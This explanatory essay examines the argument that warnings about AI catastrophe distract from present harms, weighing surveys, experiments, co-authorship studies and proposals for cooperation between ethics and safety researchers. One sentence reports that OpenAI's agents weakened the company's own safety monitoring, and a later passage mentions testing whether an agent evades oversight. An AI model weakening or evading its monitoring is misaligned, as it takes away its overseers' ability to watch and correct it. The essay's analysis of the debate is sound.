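In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now" (quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

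In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the AI researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender describe people harmed by AI through such things as wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

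Some critics also attribute a motive to AI companies' warnings about long-term risk. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's view that companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and exploited workers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed.

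AI companies may repeat warnings about superintelligent machines because the warnings make their products seem impressive, but that motive does not show whether the warnings are true. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, yet fire is a real danger. The concern is also older than the companies, since people were worrying about such machines in the mid-2000s, about a decade before OpenAI existed.

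The word "distraction" also implies that the risk does not deserve the attention it gets. Hanna and Bender think the risk is imaginary, in which case any attention is too much. That view was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now that OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Someone who thinks the risk is small but real has to compare it with present harms, and the three premises do not include that comparison.

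### Fixed and growing budgets

The third premise depends on whether warnings of catastrophe also increase the total attention given to AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, 10 of them on catastrophic risk. After a year of alarming headlines, it spends 40 hours on catastrophic risk. If the total stays at 100, the time for present harms falls from 90 hours to 60. If the headlines also lead the committee to spend 130 hours on AI, present harms still get 90. The time for present harms falls only if the total grows by less than the time for catastrophic risk does.

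*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* looks for evidence of such losses. It breaks the argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk, including more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but the paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused this and considers the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and many people with no commercial interest in AI.

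These replies weaken the claim that the warnings benefit the industry, but they are less effective against the simpler complaint that a regulator has limited staff. One of the paper's seven contributors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report* have both set bias aside, a move in the direction critics fear. Neither decision shows that total effort on bias fell, since others were meant to cover it. To find out, someone would have to compare the total staff and money devoted to bias across all the bodies involved, before and after the warnings.

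### An experiment on public concern

Public concern is easier to measure than government effort. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

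Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

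Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument applied to public concern, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how far they changed, compared with the group that read nothing:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
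|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance alone, so they also report adjusted p-values.

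Of the seven changes, only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study supports the distraction argument. It narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold after adjustment, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's published figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely there. Chance may not be the only reason the results differ, because the studies also had different designs. The second included Britons and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the third had Americans rate all of them.

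Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, even though existential harms include a catastrophe for humanity, which suggests that the question about impact did not measure severity very well.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, and no evidence about funding, because people can care about a problem that no agency funds. Hoes drew a suitably limited conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

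Warnings of extinction may not get the public's attention effectively. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, the second premise is doubtful for the general public, though warnings of extinction might still sway ministers and wealthy donors.

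### The complaint in the other direction

Some safety researchers and engineers, for their part, complain that AI ethics research produces advice too general to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller call this the **scoping argument**. Calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may matter a great deal, but engineers cannot tell from them what to change in a model or its training.

Suppose a consultant tells the hospital that its assistant should be inclusive. An engineer can't test that until someone turns it into a specific requirement, for example that answers to questions in Polish be at most two percentage points less accurate than answers to questions in English. The complaint is fair where ethics researchers leave that work undone.

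It is less fair as a contrast between the fields. "Human values", which appears in many definitions of alignment, is no easier to program than "justice". Ethics researchers also often address people other than engineers. Those who see alignment as a question of whose interests a system serves might advise a hospital to hire another pharmacist instead of buying a chatbot, and the hospital's board can follow that advice without any formula.

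### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller think both complaints help to keep researchers apart, and they tried to measure the distance. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442, each with a score:

safety terms found ÷ all safety and ethics terms found

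A score of 1 means a paper is pure safety, 0 means it is pure ethics, and anything in between means it is mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Each author's label combines the scores of all their papers.

Their main measure is **homophily**, the share of co-authorship ties that join two people in the same group. It was 83.1% among authors with at least two papers. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because each tie between the groups counts against both groups. The figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining a member of each group.

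Those 100 ties leave no room for mixed authors as a third group, yet 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed. The calculation cannot have left them out, because every tie between the two sides must involve a mixed author. Co-authors share their paper's score, so someone with only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. The arithmetic suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one side, which would split the largest group of authors between the two communities.

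Shared papers also raise homophily automatically, because two people who write all their papers together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels. The comparison shows that the pattern is not due to chance, but it does not remove the similarity that shared papers create. It would be fairer to label each author using only papers written without the co-author in question.

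Their summary also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. The detailed results give a similar figure, but for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With shuffled labels, the share was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration is therefore typical of co-authorship, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

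Another result suggests that the two camps are not completely closed. Within five steps along such chains, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers can reach each other, compared with 16.9% of pairs from different groups and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Safety researchers are close to one another, but ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers.

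The keywords can also misclassify papers. The ethics list contains "transparency" and the safety list contains "AI transparency", so a single phrase can make a paper count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller added the language model because, in a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords alone wrongly matched 41.3% of non-safety papers and 56% of non-ethics papers. They excluded preprints and journals, so they missed much of what safety researchers publish only online.

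A divide is still likely, since pairs from different groups are connected less often than they would be if labels were assigned at random. But the divide is not evidence of distraction, because groups that rarely work together do not necessarily compete for the same money. Pure ethics papers slightly outnumbered pure safety papers, 2,959 to 2,874, so the counts show no sign of one field crowding out the other. That balance partly reflects the choice of conferences, since two devoted to ethics and society supplied about a fifth of the sample.

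### What safety researchers work on

The distraction argument often assumes that safety research is mainly about future catastrophes. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh checked this by reviewing 383 papers selected from almost 2,800. They sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

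They conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making technology reliable, and that equating it with existential risk is harmful. Doing so may drive away researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and lead people who doubt that risk to oppose safety measures in general.

The result depends partly on what counts as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers that contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper on a classifier that stays accurate despite wrong labels belongs in the sample if robustness means stable performance, as it does in the engineering standards, but less obviously if it means safe behaviour. They reduced this problem by excluding papers that gave no safety reason for the work.

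The review covers mainly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023 and leaves out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. It shows that a large body of safety research deals with present systems, but it cannot show what share of all safety research that is.

Work on present systems also does not necessarily address present harms. None of the eight types is bias or discrimination, although privacy appears within two of them. A researcher who makes an image classifier less sensitive to noise is working on today's AI, but may do nothing for a man the police arrested because of a false match. Hanna and Bender could accept every number in the review and still say that safety researchers neglect people like him.

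### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas think the groups can cooperate without settling their disagreements. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an **incompletely theorized agreement**, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and some shared practical problem is urgent.

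They suggest four areas where both conditions may hold:

- norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection of public debate against disinformation;
- protection of people's autonomy against manipulation and hidden control.

One group can support a measure because it protects people at risk now, and another can support the same measure because it helps society cope with more powerful systems later. For example, a hospital board member who worries about medication errors and another who worries about loss of control over AI could both vote to log everything an AI agent does and to let any pharmacist stop it.

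Stix and Maas support their case with three historical examples. In 2003 a public quarrel between two leading scientists left nanotechnology with a crude image and, they argue, lost the field a chance to shape policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences stayed united on concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. These examples were selected, and each outcome had many other causes. The treaty, for instance, also needed two governments that wanted it. The history therefore makes the advice plausible but does not prove it.

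They acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement can break without warning because nobody has said where the common ground ends. If the hospital replaced its agent with a much weaker program, the board member who feared loss of control might stop supporting the logs while her colleague still wanted them. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is an agreement on a vague principle, such as responsible development, which commits nobody to anything and makes the disagreement harder to discuss openly. They recommend agreeing on particular measures instead, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

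Roytburg and Miller propose something similar for research. They want shared benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups of people fairly in the same test, so that researchers have to face any conflict between the two. They also suggest that safety and ethics researchers exchange methods. Interpretability tools from safety research could help auditors look for bias, and ethics researchers' methods for involving the public could help define the "human values" that alignment refers to.

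### Transformative AI without superintelligence

Part of the disagreement arises because people treat belief in powerful AI and concern for society as alternatives. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) separates how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society from how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the pace of organisational change.

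Many heads of AI companies answer "very" to the first question and "hardly" to the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation and therefore focus on slowing AI down. People at the opposite corner of the chart want technology to fit existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both questions seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure whether AI can automate AI research instead of assuming that this will lead to superintelligence.

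This position weakens the distraction argument. If human institutions largely determine how AI affects society, repairing them helps with both present and later harms. Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can return to paper prescriptions within an hour is better able to cope with both a small software fault and a large attack.

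Their essay announces a new research organisation and states an outlook rather than reporting a study, so it gives little evidence that the middle position is right. Its argument is weakest for harms that do not depend on anybody adopting AI, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Slow institutions limit how fast AI spreads through hospitals, but they may also take longer to detect intrusions.

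### Whether broad definitions unite the groups

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a conception of AI safety that covers every kind of safety concern. A broad definition can help in practice by bringing researchers who study bias and those who study loss of control to the same conference or advisory panel, where they may find they need the same access to a company's models.

A broad definition of safety can also repel people, because they may object to any of the concerns it includes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that emphasizing extinction will alienate people who doubt that risk, but emphasizing bias alienates others. The American commerce secretary complained of "censorship" when he removed "safety" from his institute's name.

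A broad definition also does not settle which concern should come first. Suppose the hospital sets aside £100,000 for "AI safety", and a bias audit and a test of whether its agent evades oversight would each cost £80,000, so it can pay for only one. Both sides welcomed the budget because each assumed that "AI safety" meant its own concern. Their disagreement emerges only when the money arrives, and one side will feel cheated. Stix and Maas describe this as a danger of vague principles.

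Broad terms also make the distraction argument harder to test. If a hospital reports only that spending on safety doubled, nobody can tell whether spending on bias rose or fell to zero. A funder or government could use the broad term for the whole programme and publish a separate spending figure for each kind of harm. This could keep both people concerned with present harms and people concerned with long-term risk involved, and show each group how much was spent on its concerns.
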